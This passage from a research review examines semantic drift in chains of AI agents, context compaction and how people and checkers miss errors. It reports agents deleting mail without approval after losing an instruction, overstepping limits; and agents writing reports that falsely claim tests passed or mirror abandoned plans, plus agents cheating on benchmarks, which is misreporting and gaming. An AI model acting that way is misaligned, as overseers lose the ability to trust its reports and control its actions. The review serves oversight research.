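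Some of the improvement comes from the choice of models. The average score reported for LLaMA-3-70B matches the third agent's average to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average matches that of the first agents. GPT-5.3 therefore apparently always wrote first in these runs and LLaMA always wrote third, so comparing the first and last agents also compares two models. A separate test varied the order. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when the same model wrote first. On that comparison, writing later lowered the score by about 0.09, compared with 0.15 in the headline result.

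Jamshidi and colleagues also propose a formula in which each agent preserves a fraction 1 − h of the information, where h is its hallucination score. With the scores they measured, three agents would preserve about 27% of the information. The formula is an assumption, and it fits poorly with the two-point fall in factual accuracy over the same three agents. But it raises the question of whether errors multiply or only add up, which matters for agents that run for hours.

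### A mathematical limit, and what it assumes

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, argue that they add up. They consider agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside data and programs. For each call t, they compare the model's response with the facts it should contain and compute a distortion Δₜ between 0 and 1. The score combines a count of matching facts with the distance between embeddings. The total over T calls is

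D(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

The proof tracks a forecast of this total, which an observer updates after every call. A new response can raise or lower the forecast, but the expected change is zero, because an observer who expected the forecast to rise would already have raised it. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A standard theorem, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, limits how far a martingale is likely to stray from its starting value if no single step can move it much.

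The single-step limit depends on three assumptions:

- The influence of a response on later calls shrinks by a factor β with each step.
- One response directly affects at most B later queries, and β × B is below 1.
- A small change in the model's input has only a limited effect on its response, which a number α between 0 and 1 expresses.

One response can then move the forecast by at most c = 1 + α/(1 − βB). With probability at least 1 − η, the total exceeds its expected value by no more than

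c × √(2T ln(1/η))

This margin grows with the square root of the number of calls, so four times as many calls only double it.

Fan and colleagues' conclusion that agents of this kind can't suffer an exponential build-up of errors follows from how they define distortion. Each call contributes at most 1, so ten calls can't total more than 10, however badly the model does. The margin is also too wide to be informative for short chains. With β = 0.7, B = 1, α = 1 and a 5% risk, it is about 33 over ten calls. Even with α = 0, where a response has no effect beyond the next call, it is 7.7, on top of a measured average of about 5.

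The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Over ten calls, the total averaged 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, or roughly 0.5 per call. The rate stayed nearly constant in chains of up to 60 calls, so early errors did little to make later calls worse in this setting. However, the tools always returned the same stored answers, so every call brought in reliable material from outside the chain, which a chain of translations never receives. The total also counts errors made along the way and does not measure how far the last response is from the user's original request.

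Fan and colleagues report that giving embeddings more weight cuts distortion by 80%, but this changes only how distortion is measured and leaves the responses as they were. They also advise returning to an authoritative source about every nine calls, because 0.7ⁿ falls below 0.05 when n reaches nine. They set the 0.7 themselves when they generated the test queries, and they chose the 5% threshold, so other systems will need other intervals. Returning to the source is sound advice whatever the interval, because rereading it lifts the limit set by the data-processing inequality.

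### What compaction leaves out

After compaction, an agent has only a summary to work from, like the call that wrote the claimant's letter. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out that agents such as Codex and Claude Code also write each new summary from the previous one, because summarizing the full history again would be too slow and expensive. In their example, summarizing 800,000 tokens from scratch costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes each time.

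They also prove a limit on what a summary can do. Suppose one person has the history and can send a single message to another, who can't reply and must later answer a question about the history. The shortest message that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest summary that does the same. Both are difficult because the writer has to decide what to keep before anyone knows the question.

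Tirmazi and colleagues then tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items. They told it that the summary would be used only to check whether an item was on the list, but answers based on the summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such checks, did much better at the same size. The test shows how far a summary can fall short of the theoretical best, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary work, since few users need a prose summary to preserve 15,000 arbitrary items.

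Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In one test, an agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules, stated only in the first message: it must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The prompt for each summary asked the model to keep the user's constraints, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65.

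This loss slows down too. If every summary dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first did, about 2.9 of the three rules would be gone by the tenth. Differences between models are clearly part of the reason here. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average and never lacked all three, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 on average. The models also compacted at different rates, so the later averages may give more weight to models that lose more rules.

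The loss of rules hardly showed in the task scores. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction began. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting and only about once or twice at the highest. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed roughly level, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers dropped from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it compacted most often.

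An agent can usually recover much of what a summary leaves out about its work by reopening the files it has written, but those files won't contain a rule that appeared only in the conversation. Saving the whole history to a file that the agent could consult did not raise scores. Agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so these results don't show that forgetting the rules led to cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

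Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. The next summary preserved 81% of the users' 269 constraints. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. They think a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, and an agent can continue without a record of what it must not do.

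Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the inbox case, including the instruction to wait for approval, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of those 30.

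The earlier part of each session is an imperfect comparison, because the agent had not yet received the message to continue. A better comparison starts from the same summaries and mailbox but repeats the instruction in that message. The agent then deleted mail in 13 sessions, down from 30. This supports Summer Yue's explanation of what happened to her inbox, but can't confirm it. It also shows that an agent can fail to follow an instruction even when it is present. In one of the sessions, the summary had not only omitted the rule but also changed the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam.

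Wang and colleagues then measured the loss more widely with a set of tests called CONPACT, which Salle and colleagues cite as COMPINT. They inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations and research sessions, mostly of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods they tested kept an average of 17% of the instructions. In one set of 10,000-token conversations, the best methods kept about 90%. Instructions near the end survived more often than those at the start, and labeling instructions as important also helped.

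The gap between 17% here and 81% in the real coding sessions is large. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open-weight models and mostly inserted instructions that had little to do with the surrounding text. Inserting such instructions can't explain the whole gap, because no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints already present in a set of real coding tasks. The choice of model probably explains much of the rest. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material.

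As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose keeping standing instructions in a separate list instead of in the summary. A small model copies any such instructions from each user message into the list, and the system attaches the list to every summary. The lists contained 90–95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, only one of which followed the instruction, the agent chose that answer 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%.

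## Why readers of the final output miss the change

Most people who receive a report from a chain of agents read only the report. The argument that they will miss semantic drift rests on five premises:

- The final text is fluent and consistent with itself.
- The original claim no longer appears in a form that anyone could check.
- The wrong version is plausible.
- The trace that would reveal the change is too long to read.
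- People who do read it misjudge which step caused which.

There is fairly strong evidence that the errors look plausible and that the traces go unread. There is weaker evidence that the checkable form disappears, the claim that matters most to the study that tests the argument most directly.

### One wrong figure, four agents

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into 300–500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher receives only the previous agent's text.

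Their main example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion:

- The researcher reports $71.2 billion.
- The analyst computes a rise of 8.3% on the previous year.
- The writer describes "significant cost headwinds", with costs up 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions.
- The reviewer approves a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

The final output attaches a trend and a cause to the wrong figure, and the reviewer has no reason to object because the statements agree with one another. The example may be an illustration rather than one of the measured cases, because its figure is off by 12.8%, whereas the experiment changed dollar amounts by 15–40%.

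For the experiment, Singh and Pawar used 140 questions with known answers about real filings. For each question, a program altered two or three figures in the researcher's output before the analyst saw it, for a total of 346. Two checkers then examined the text from every stage. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without any source documents, and the other was a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct answers and with the researcher's original text. The table shows the share of errors each checker found.

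| Text from | GPT-4o without sources | Program with the answers | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came before the reviewer, when the analyst turned figures into calculations and the writer turned the calculations into prose. Singh and Pawar don't report how often GPT-4o flagged correct figures, so its 72.0% could partly reflect a tendency to flag almost anything.

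### Does the checkable form disappear?

Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to later stages destroying the information needed to verify the original claim. Their example doesn't fit this explanation well, because the writer's sentence still contains the figure of $71.2 billion, which anyone with Boeing's filing could check. The program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final reports, slightly more than one stage earlier. For 244 of the 346 errors, at least one checker succeeded at every stage.

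Some of the decline may occur simply because wrong figures drop out of the text, leaving checkers nothing to flag. In a second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash played all four agents. Without any checks, 96.8% of the wrong figures appeared in the researcher's text, 92.2% in the analyst's, 65.9% in the writer's and 60.7% in the final report. The two experiments used different models, so their percentages can't be subtracted from one another, but some of the 82 errors that neither checker found in the final reports were probably no longer there.

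An error can drop out of the final output and still do harm. If the Boeing report had kept the 8.3% rise and dropped the $71.2 billion, the reader would have a wrong result without the figure that exposes it. They would then miss the error unless they looked up both years' costs and redid the calculation. Singh and Pawar don't count such cases separately.

### Checks at handoffs and a check at the end

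The second experiment compared a system with no checks, one that ran a number-matching program on the final report, and one that ran the same program at each of the three handoffs. At each handoff, the program marked wrong values and instructed the next agent to correct them. Singh and Pawar call these handoff checks gates. The wrong figure remained in the final report in 60.7% of cases without checks, 58.4% with the end check and 16.2% with gates. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies its claims at all.

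The comparison can't support that conclusion, because placement was not the only difference. The end check could report errors, but no later stage could correct them. Its result therefore had to be close to the result without checks, and the gap of 2.3 points is presumably variation between runs. A fairer comparison would use an end check that sends the faulty report back for correction. Since the similar program in the first experiment found two-thirds of the errors in final reports, such a check might have removed many of them.

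The gates also had the correct values to compare against. A real system would need access to the filings at every handoff, and it could then give a final checker the same access. Gates still have one clear advantage, because they stop later agents from building on a wrong figure. A final checker that corrects $71.2 billion to $63.1 billion must also find the 8.3% and the paragraph about supply chains that were based on the wrong figure.

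Singh and Pawar model the process as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. An error passes from raw fact to calculation to narrative and finally becomes invisible. They take the share of errors that escaped each gate and multiply:

P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

If each of the three gates had an independent chance of catching each error, together they would catch about 89% of errors. They caught 76.9%, and the first gate alone caught 75.4%. All three ran the same program and tended to miss the same errors. For example, the program can't match 71200 in a table whose figures are in millions with "$71.2B", and if the first gate misses an error for such a reason, the others may miss it too.

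Most of the wrong figures were already gone from the text by the third gate, yet the claim that errors embedded in prose are almost impossible to recover is based on the 89.3% of errors that escaped that gate. The last column below shows each gate's catches divided by the number of errors still in the text, assuming that a gate can catch only those.

| Gate after | Wrong figures still in the text | Caught, of all errors | Caught, of those present |
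|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Calculation barely reduced the program's success on this measure. Prose may have reduced it more, though the errors that reached the third gate were also the hardest to remove.

In the table, the first gate caught three-quarters of the errors, yet 70.2% of the wrong figures still appeared in the analyst's text, so the analyst apparently often ignored the correction. The second and third gates found almost no new errors, but they could repeat corrections that an earlier agent had not carried out, a benefit the model does not include. Singh and Pawar's advice that the third gate is economically unjustified when resources are limited may therefore be too hasty.

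In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught a wrong figure, the next agent removed it without supplying the right one. A model scored the reports for internal consistency, giving them 3.93 out of 5 with gates, 4.44 with the end check and 4.16 with no checks. The end check had changed nothing, so it can't explain the difference between the last two scores, and how much the gates lowered consistency is uncertain.

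All 346 errors were altered numbers in financial reports. A program that compares numbers would miss a summary that changes "may cause" to "causes" or leaves out an order to wait. Singh and Pawar also didn't test changes below 5%, which they think may be more common in some fields.

### Errors that look right

Another of their tests supports the premise about plausibility. Four models looked for the altered figures in the researcher's text, again without sources. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them and Qwen3.5, the best, found 87.0%. Every model found altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts. Without the source, a reader can judge only whether a figure is plausible. Adding several points to a profit margin can make it look odd, but few readers would know that $71.2 billion is wrong for Boeing's costs.

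In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work on Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes introduced one that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Many had looked for problems, but with generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

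Semantic drift often gives readers no obvious sign of a problem, such as a citation to a non-existent article or a task that visibly fails. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that such a citation "snapped me out of it", and another said they rarely looked at what an agent was doing "unless it is not working".

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) reports brain recordings from 27 people reading AI-generated text. Their brain responses to false and true words differed only when they recognised the falsehood. The paper attributes this to fluent, plausible text weakening the brain's detection of conflict. But readers who didn't know the relevant facts would produce the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence that fluency is the cause.

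Omissions are probably harder to notice than additions, because they leave no text for the reader to question. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026), software that looks for errors in AI summaries missed removed content more often than added content, and a reader who has only the summary is even less able to notice what was removed.

Training may make the problem worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training models on human approval rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people can't easily spot. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and it applies most to work that reviewers can't test.

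People are better at noticing a change of meaning when they can see the texts from before and after it. *When Workflows Stay Stable but Meaning Moves in Agentic Analyst Pipelines* (Russell, 2026) describes monitoring systems in which an event keeps its label on a dashboard while news reports shift from calling it an accident to calling it an attack. Two people read the headlines and excerpts behind such labels for 37 periods and judged whether the framing had changed since the period before. They matched the reference answers in 31 and 33 periods. The best model condition, using GPT-5.5, matched 29 and missed 8 of the 17 changes. The comparison favours the people, because the reference answers were based on their own judgements, but it still shows that readers can notice such changes.

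### Traces too long to read

The trace contains those texts, but few people read it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median final report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session.

A short report has to leave out most actions, so the figure alone is no cause for alarm. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of broad action types, such as reading and editing files, in the plan, the report and the log. When an agent kept to its stated plan, the report tended to match the log. More worryingly, the further the agent strayed, the more the report resembled the abandoned plan. A developer who reads only the report would then see the task as the agent had planned it.

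Some claims had no support in the log. One report ended "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another said that the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. The study can't establish how common such claims are, because the model used to judge them matched a human reader's judgment only 56% of the time, and its errors usually favoured the agent.

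Some developers start overseeing an agent before its final report. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent and watched it work. But *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and Dizon, 2026), a small study of software engineers, found that their engagement consistently declined as a task went on. At the largest scale, people can't read everything. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. AI monitors do most of the reviewing and pass on what they flag.

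People can miss errors even when they open the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the correct answer.

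The last study tested whether a better display would help. Participants saw finished answers, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes to judge each one. They could read the whole trace and browse the web. One display showed the ordinary trace, and the other added lists of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links from both to the evidence.

| | Ordinary trace | Improved display |
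|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (guessing gives 50%) | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The middle row follows from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' reported averages. The improved display helped participants recognise two more correct answers but no more wrong ones, and it made them more confident in their mistakes. The display ticked off any requirement that the trace recorded as met, even if the agent had not met it, which may explain some of that confidence. With 12 participants, the differences are uncertain, but accepting nearly half of the wrong answers is a poor result when checking was the participants' only job.

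Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. In the second study, participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, correctly assessing only 39% of the wrong answers. With a checklist of requirements and assumptions, they correctly assessed 65%, though the tasks differed between displays. A sensible sequence of steps can include one that was carried out badly, so a reader who judges only the sequence may never look at the error.

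### Which step caused which?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can identify the influential steps in a chain of thought. They used reasoning by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 grade-school mathematics problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a chosen later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

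Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a chosen sentence and asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. It also showed how the model would have continued without the influential sentence. Participants averaged 29.0% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reached 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the popular answer was right only 40% of the time. Neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question helped.

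Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The second score is below chance, which suggests that participants were following misleading cues for Qwen3 rather than just guessing.

The test measures which earlier sentence led the model to write its next one, and this can differ from the sentence that supplied the fact. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the chosen sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not an earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model went on to something else, although it could still read the distance in the problem.

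Someone looking for semantic drift often needs to find only where a fact changed. If a leaflet gives a dose of 15 mg and the final text gives 50 mg, a reader can search the intermediate outputs for the first one that contains the 50 mg dose. This requires no theory of how the model works. The findings of Levy and colleagues matter more when the reader wants to know why a model reached a conclusion, such as that it no longer needed approval. The findings are also limited to easy mathematics problems and to reasoning within a single model call.

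### When checking the result is enough

Many developers prefer to test results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Agents regularly find valid routes that a test's designers didn't expect, and a test that requires a fixed sequence of steps fails them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly recommends outcome-based checks for complex tasks, but says they should also cover whether the agent's steps were safe.

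An agent's final text does not prove that the agent did what it says. Anthropic defines the outcome as the state of the world after the agent has finished. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the test is whether the database contains a reservation.

The approach works well for code with thorough tests. The tests run the program, so they fail if drift has changed behaviour they cover, no matter how many summaries came between the request and the code or how convincing the agent's report is. Code was also the exception in the document-editing experiment described earlier, where most models could edit Python files repeatedly with little damage. But passing tests can give false reassurance, since the silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the available checks.

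A check of the final output can work for prose too if the checker can consult the sources. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed short financial briefs that each contained at most one wrong figure. It could look up single lines in the companies' accounts. With one lookup it caught a third of the errors, and with nine it caught all of them. The briefs covered only three measures for three companies. A long report would need many more lookups, and checking the stated figures would not reveal omissions.

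Testing only the final result can't show whether an agent met requirements that don't affect that result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined τ-bench, a test in which agents serve airline and retail customers under written rules. GPT-5 checked the successful runs for broken rules, false statements, and ignored customer wishes or questions. Between 27% and 78% of these runs contained at least one such fault, depending on the model and the type of customer. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on the original score, but Kimi led by 27% to 16% when only faultless runs counted.

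Cao and colleagues reviewed by hand all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged, and confirmed about 94% of them. The review couldn't reveal faults that GPT-5 had missed, and GPT-5 was also one of the three models under test. A misquoted rule counts the same as a forbidden refund, so the count is a poor measure of how much harm the faults would do. The confirmed runs do show that the database can be correct even when the customer has been told something false.

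The agents' task scores also hardly changed when compaction dropped the user's constraints from their summaries. A developer can write a test for such a constraint only after thinking of it, and the test may need more information than the final result provides. Anthropic regularly reads transcripts as part of evaluation, but acknowledges that manual review doesn't scale. If Summer Yue's agent had deleted only old promotional mail, her inbox would have looked the same whether or not she had approved the deletions. To tell whether she had, a checker would have needed her original instruction, her reply and the time of each deletion.

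## How a change of meaning is measured

Suppose a stage receives "The hospital has sold the clinic a scanner for $40,000" and has to pass it on with its meaning intact. It might write any of these:

- The hospital has not sold the clinic a scanner for $40,000.
- The hospital has sold the clinic a scanner for $90,000.
- The clinic has sold the hospital a scanner for $40,000.
- The clinic has bought a scanner from the hospital for $40,000.

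The negation, the changed price and the swapped roles are drift, while the paraphrase is harmless. Counting shared words wrongly ranks the paraphrase as the largest change. This measure divides the number of distinct words that occur in both sentences by the number that occur in either. The overlap with the source is 0.90 for the negation, 0.80 for the changed price, 1.00 for the swapped roles and 0.73 for the paraphrase.

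The table gives the result to expect from six other instruments.

| Instrument | Negation | Changed price | Swapped roles | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Small | Small | Small | Small, perhaps the largest of the four |
| Entailment in both directions | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction, but easy to miss | Entailment both ways |
| Single claims | The sale fails | The price fails | Seller and buyer fail | All pass |
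| Questions and answers | Depends on the questions | Price differs | Seller and buyer differ | Answers agree |
| Language model as judge | Changed | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Parser for sales records | Depends on the fields | Price differs | Seller and buyer differ | Records agree |

### Embedding distance

The cheapest of these instruments turns both texts into embeddings, a and b, and computes

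distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way, so identical texts have a distance of 0. Unrelated texts have a distance closer to 1.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a "drift guard" from a working agent system, which raised an alarm when a rewritten instruction was at a distance of more than 0.4 from the original. The guard approved everything it received, including 15 faithful rewrites and 56 edits that broke the meaning. The largest distance for any of the 56 was 0.17. One of them, at a distance of 0.04, turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an order to administer the drug.

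Lowering the threshold would hardly have helped, because broken rewrites tended to have smaller distances than faithful ones. Frias checked how often the faithful rewrite had the smaller distance, where guessing gives 50%. On two sets of instructions, it did so 43% and 44% of the time for negations, 16% and 7% for changed quantities, and 0% and 13% for rules weakened from "must" to "should".

The likely reason is that a writer can reverse an instruction by changing one word, whereas a faithful rewording may replace nearly every word. In Frias's material, the word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full rewordings. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants, changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, but negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for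 Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that research has mostly defined text similarity by topic, which a sentence and its negation share.

A change of fact can also look smaller than a change of form. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, had a model replace only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, for example crediting *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Wallace. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 between the true and false versions, but only 0.36 between full-sentence answers and the same answers given as a bare name, such as "Paris".

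Embeddings do contain some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two best embedding models put 79–90% of pairs in the right order. The test had only ten pairs of each kind, so these percentages are rough, but zero alarms in 56 is a clear enough result for that guard. After Hoche and colleagues trained their model to compare answers to a given question, the false versions scored 0.45 and the bare names 0.57, which is the right order by a small margin.

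### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. An evaluator who runs it in both directions can distinguish the five relations described earlier.

Swapped roles are a risk because the altered sentence contains exactly the same words as its source. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an entailment model often treated shared wording as entailment, even when the second statement was meaningless. The model also treated accusations and other reported speech as fact. For "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip", it assigned high probabilities to statements implying that the cold weather had come. Such a model could therefore miss the dropped hedges described earlier.

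Averaging the two directions discards the difference between them, which is what makes the method useful. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest correct answer to each question with the longest. In one pair, the short answer was "Charles Darwin" and the long one was a full sentence naming him as a book's author and giving the book's date. The average entailment probability was 0.29. Hoche and colleagues attribute this low average to the extra detail in the long answers, which the short answers can't entail. But if the long answers had entailed the short ones with near certainty, the average would have been about 0.5 or more. The model must often have failed to detect entailment in that direction too, perhaps because a bare name is not a statement.

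An entailment model can also work well on one set of texts and fail on another. In Frias's audit, one model ordered 83% of pairs correctly on the first set of instructions but only 53%, close to chance, on a second set written separately.

### Single claims

A long output can be wrong in one place and right everywhere else. Many evaluators therefore have a model split it into short statements and check each one, as Mohamed and colleagues did with their repeated translations. There are two useful fractions:

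support = output claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the output

coverage = source claims that the output preserves ÷ all claims in the source

Additions and alterations lower support, and omissions lower coverage. A permitted summary should have high support and may have low coverage. Splitting the text into claims also shows what changed. If the scanner's price becomes $90,000, the claims about the seller and the buyer still pass, and only the claim about the price fails.

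However, the splitting is itself a stage and can introduce drift. For example, it might turn "Send the report if the lawyers approve it" into "Send the report". In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) used GPT-4o to extract facts from English sentences about COVID-19, then removed the facts that an entailment model judged to contradict the sentence. This reduced the average number of facts per sentence from 3.61 to 3.08. Some of the 15% removed were probably bad extractions, and others may have been correct facts that the entailment model misjudged.

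A claim also has to make sense outside its paragraph. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the source sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998", where "it" is the programming language Plankalkül. Given only this sentence, an entailment model found no support for the claim that Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The surrounding text would have identified "it", but including such text often exceeded the model's 512-token limit.

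### Questions and answers

If two texts mean the same, a reader should be able to answer the same questions from either. Ki and colleagues built AskQE on this idea for English speakers who must decide whether to use a translation they can't read. A model writes questions about the source and answers each one twice, first from the source and then from a machine translation of the output back into English. With N questions, the score is

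score = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from source, answer from output)

where D measures how similar two answers are, for example by their shared words, from 0 to 1.

When the researchers planted errors, AskQE's average score was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for phrases with an altered meaning. The gap was far smaller on real translations, where the average was 0.736 for the mildest errors and 0.688 for critical ones. Decisions to accept or reject a translation based on the score still matched professional translators' ratings 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the best other automatic measure tested. AskQE had difficulty detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" to "very small", and added details that the context already implied.

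Whether questions reveal a change in negation depends on what they ask. A model that reads "The hospital has not sold the clinic a scanner for $40,000" might still answer "$40,000" when asked the price. Asking whether the sale took place would expose the change, but only about 16% of AskQE's questions asked whether something was true. Models also handle negated questions poorly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated questions that models had answered correctly, and the answer changed in only 28.9–62.6% of cases, depending on the model.

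Comparing free-text answers brings back the problem of similar wording. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a study of sign language translation, avoids it with multiple-choice questions. A model writes the questions from a human reference translation and gives each one four plausible wrong answers. The score is the share of questions that a model can answer correctly from the output alone. The number of questions matters because a change that no question covers can't affect the score. Short subtitles produced about 3 questions each, and longer sentences based on Wikipedia produced about 11.

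### A language model as judge

A judge compares the source with the output and decides whether the meaning has changed. Unlike the other instruments, it can also consider the task's instructions, so an evaluator can specify which changes are permitted.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested judges on errors of known origin. They started with 275 questions and passages that answered them, and had a model change one fact consistently throughout each set of passages. For example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% rise, and a verdict for the defence became one for the plaintiff. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages, and the same three models then judged every answer against the original passages.

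The judges flagged an error 84.6% of the time when an answer had adopted the altered fact, and 66.7% of the time when it contained both versions. They were about as likely to catch errors in their own model's answers as in those of other models. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the altered fact. In 22, the judge had found a different, genuine error, and none of the 25 was a clear false alarm. The changes included negations, numbers and reversed relations, but there is no breakdown of how many of each the judges caught, so they could be weak at catching one kind despite a high overall rate.

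Judges can fail when the source conflicts with what they already know. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had thirteen judges grade answers against a reference answer, then grade the same answers against a different reference. Accuracy fell by nearly 60 points in one condition and hardly at all in others. This is a serious weakness for measuring drift. If a stage replaces an unusual figure in the source with the familiar one, a judge that relies on its own knowledge may approve the output.

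An evaluator can test a judge before using it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this with altered copies of the same text. Some alterations reverse the correct verdict, while others change only the layout, wording or length. A good judge changes its verdict for the first kind and keeps it for the second. The four scanner sentences are a small version of this test.

### Parsers for one kind of document

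A parser extracts the important parts of a document into fixed fields, so a program can compare values instead of wording. In the document-editing test described earlier, Laban and colleagues based 40% of a recipe's score on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. They tuned such weights by deleting parts of documents and checking that the scores fell in proportion. The general-purpose measures they tried, including embeddings and a GPT-5.4 judge, explained at most 25% of the variance in the parsers' scores on the harder cases. Embeddings and judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly, while measures of shared text penalised harmless rewording.

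The parsers are the standard for those results, but a parser can't detect a change in anything it has no field for. A parser for sales records might extract the seller, buyer, item and price. It would detect the swapped roles, but it would record the negated sentence as an ordinary sale unless it also had a field for whether the sale happened. Each kind of document also needs its own parser, and nobody can write one for a free-form discussion.

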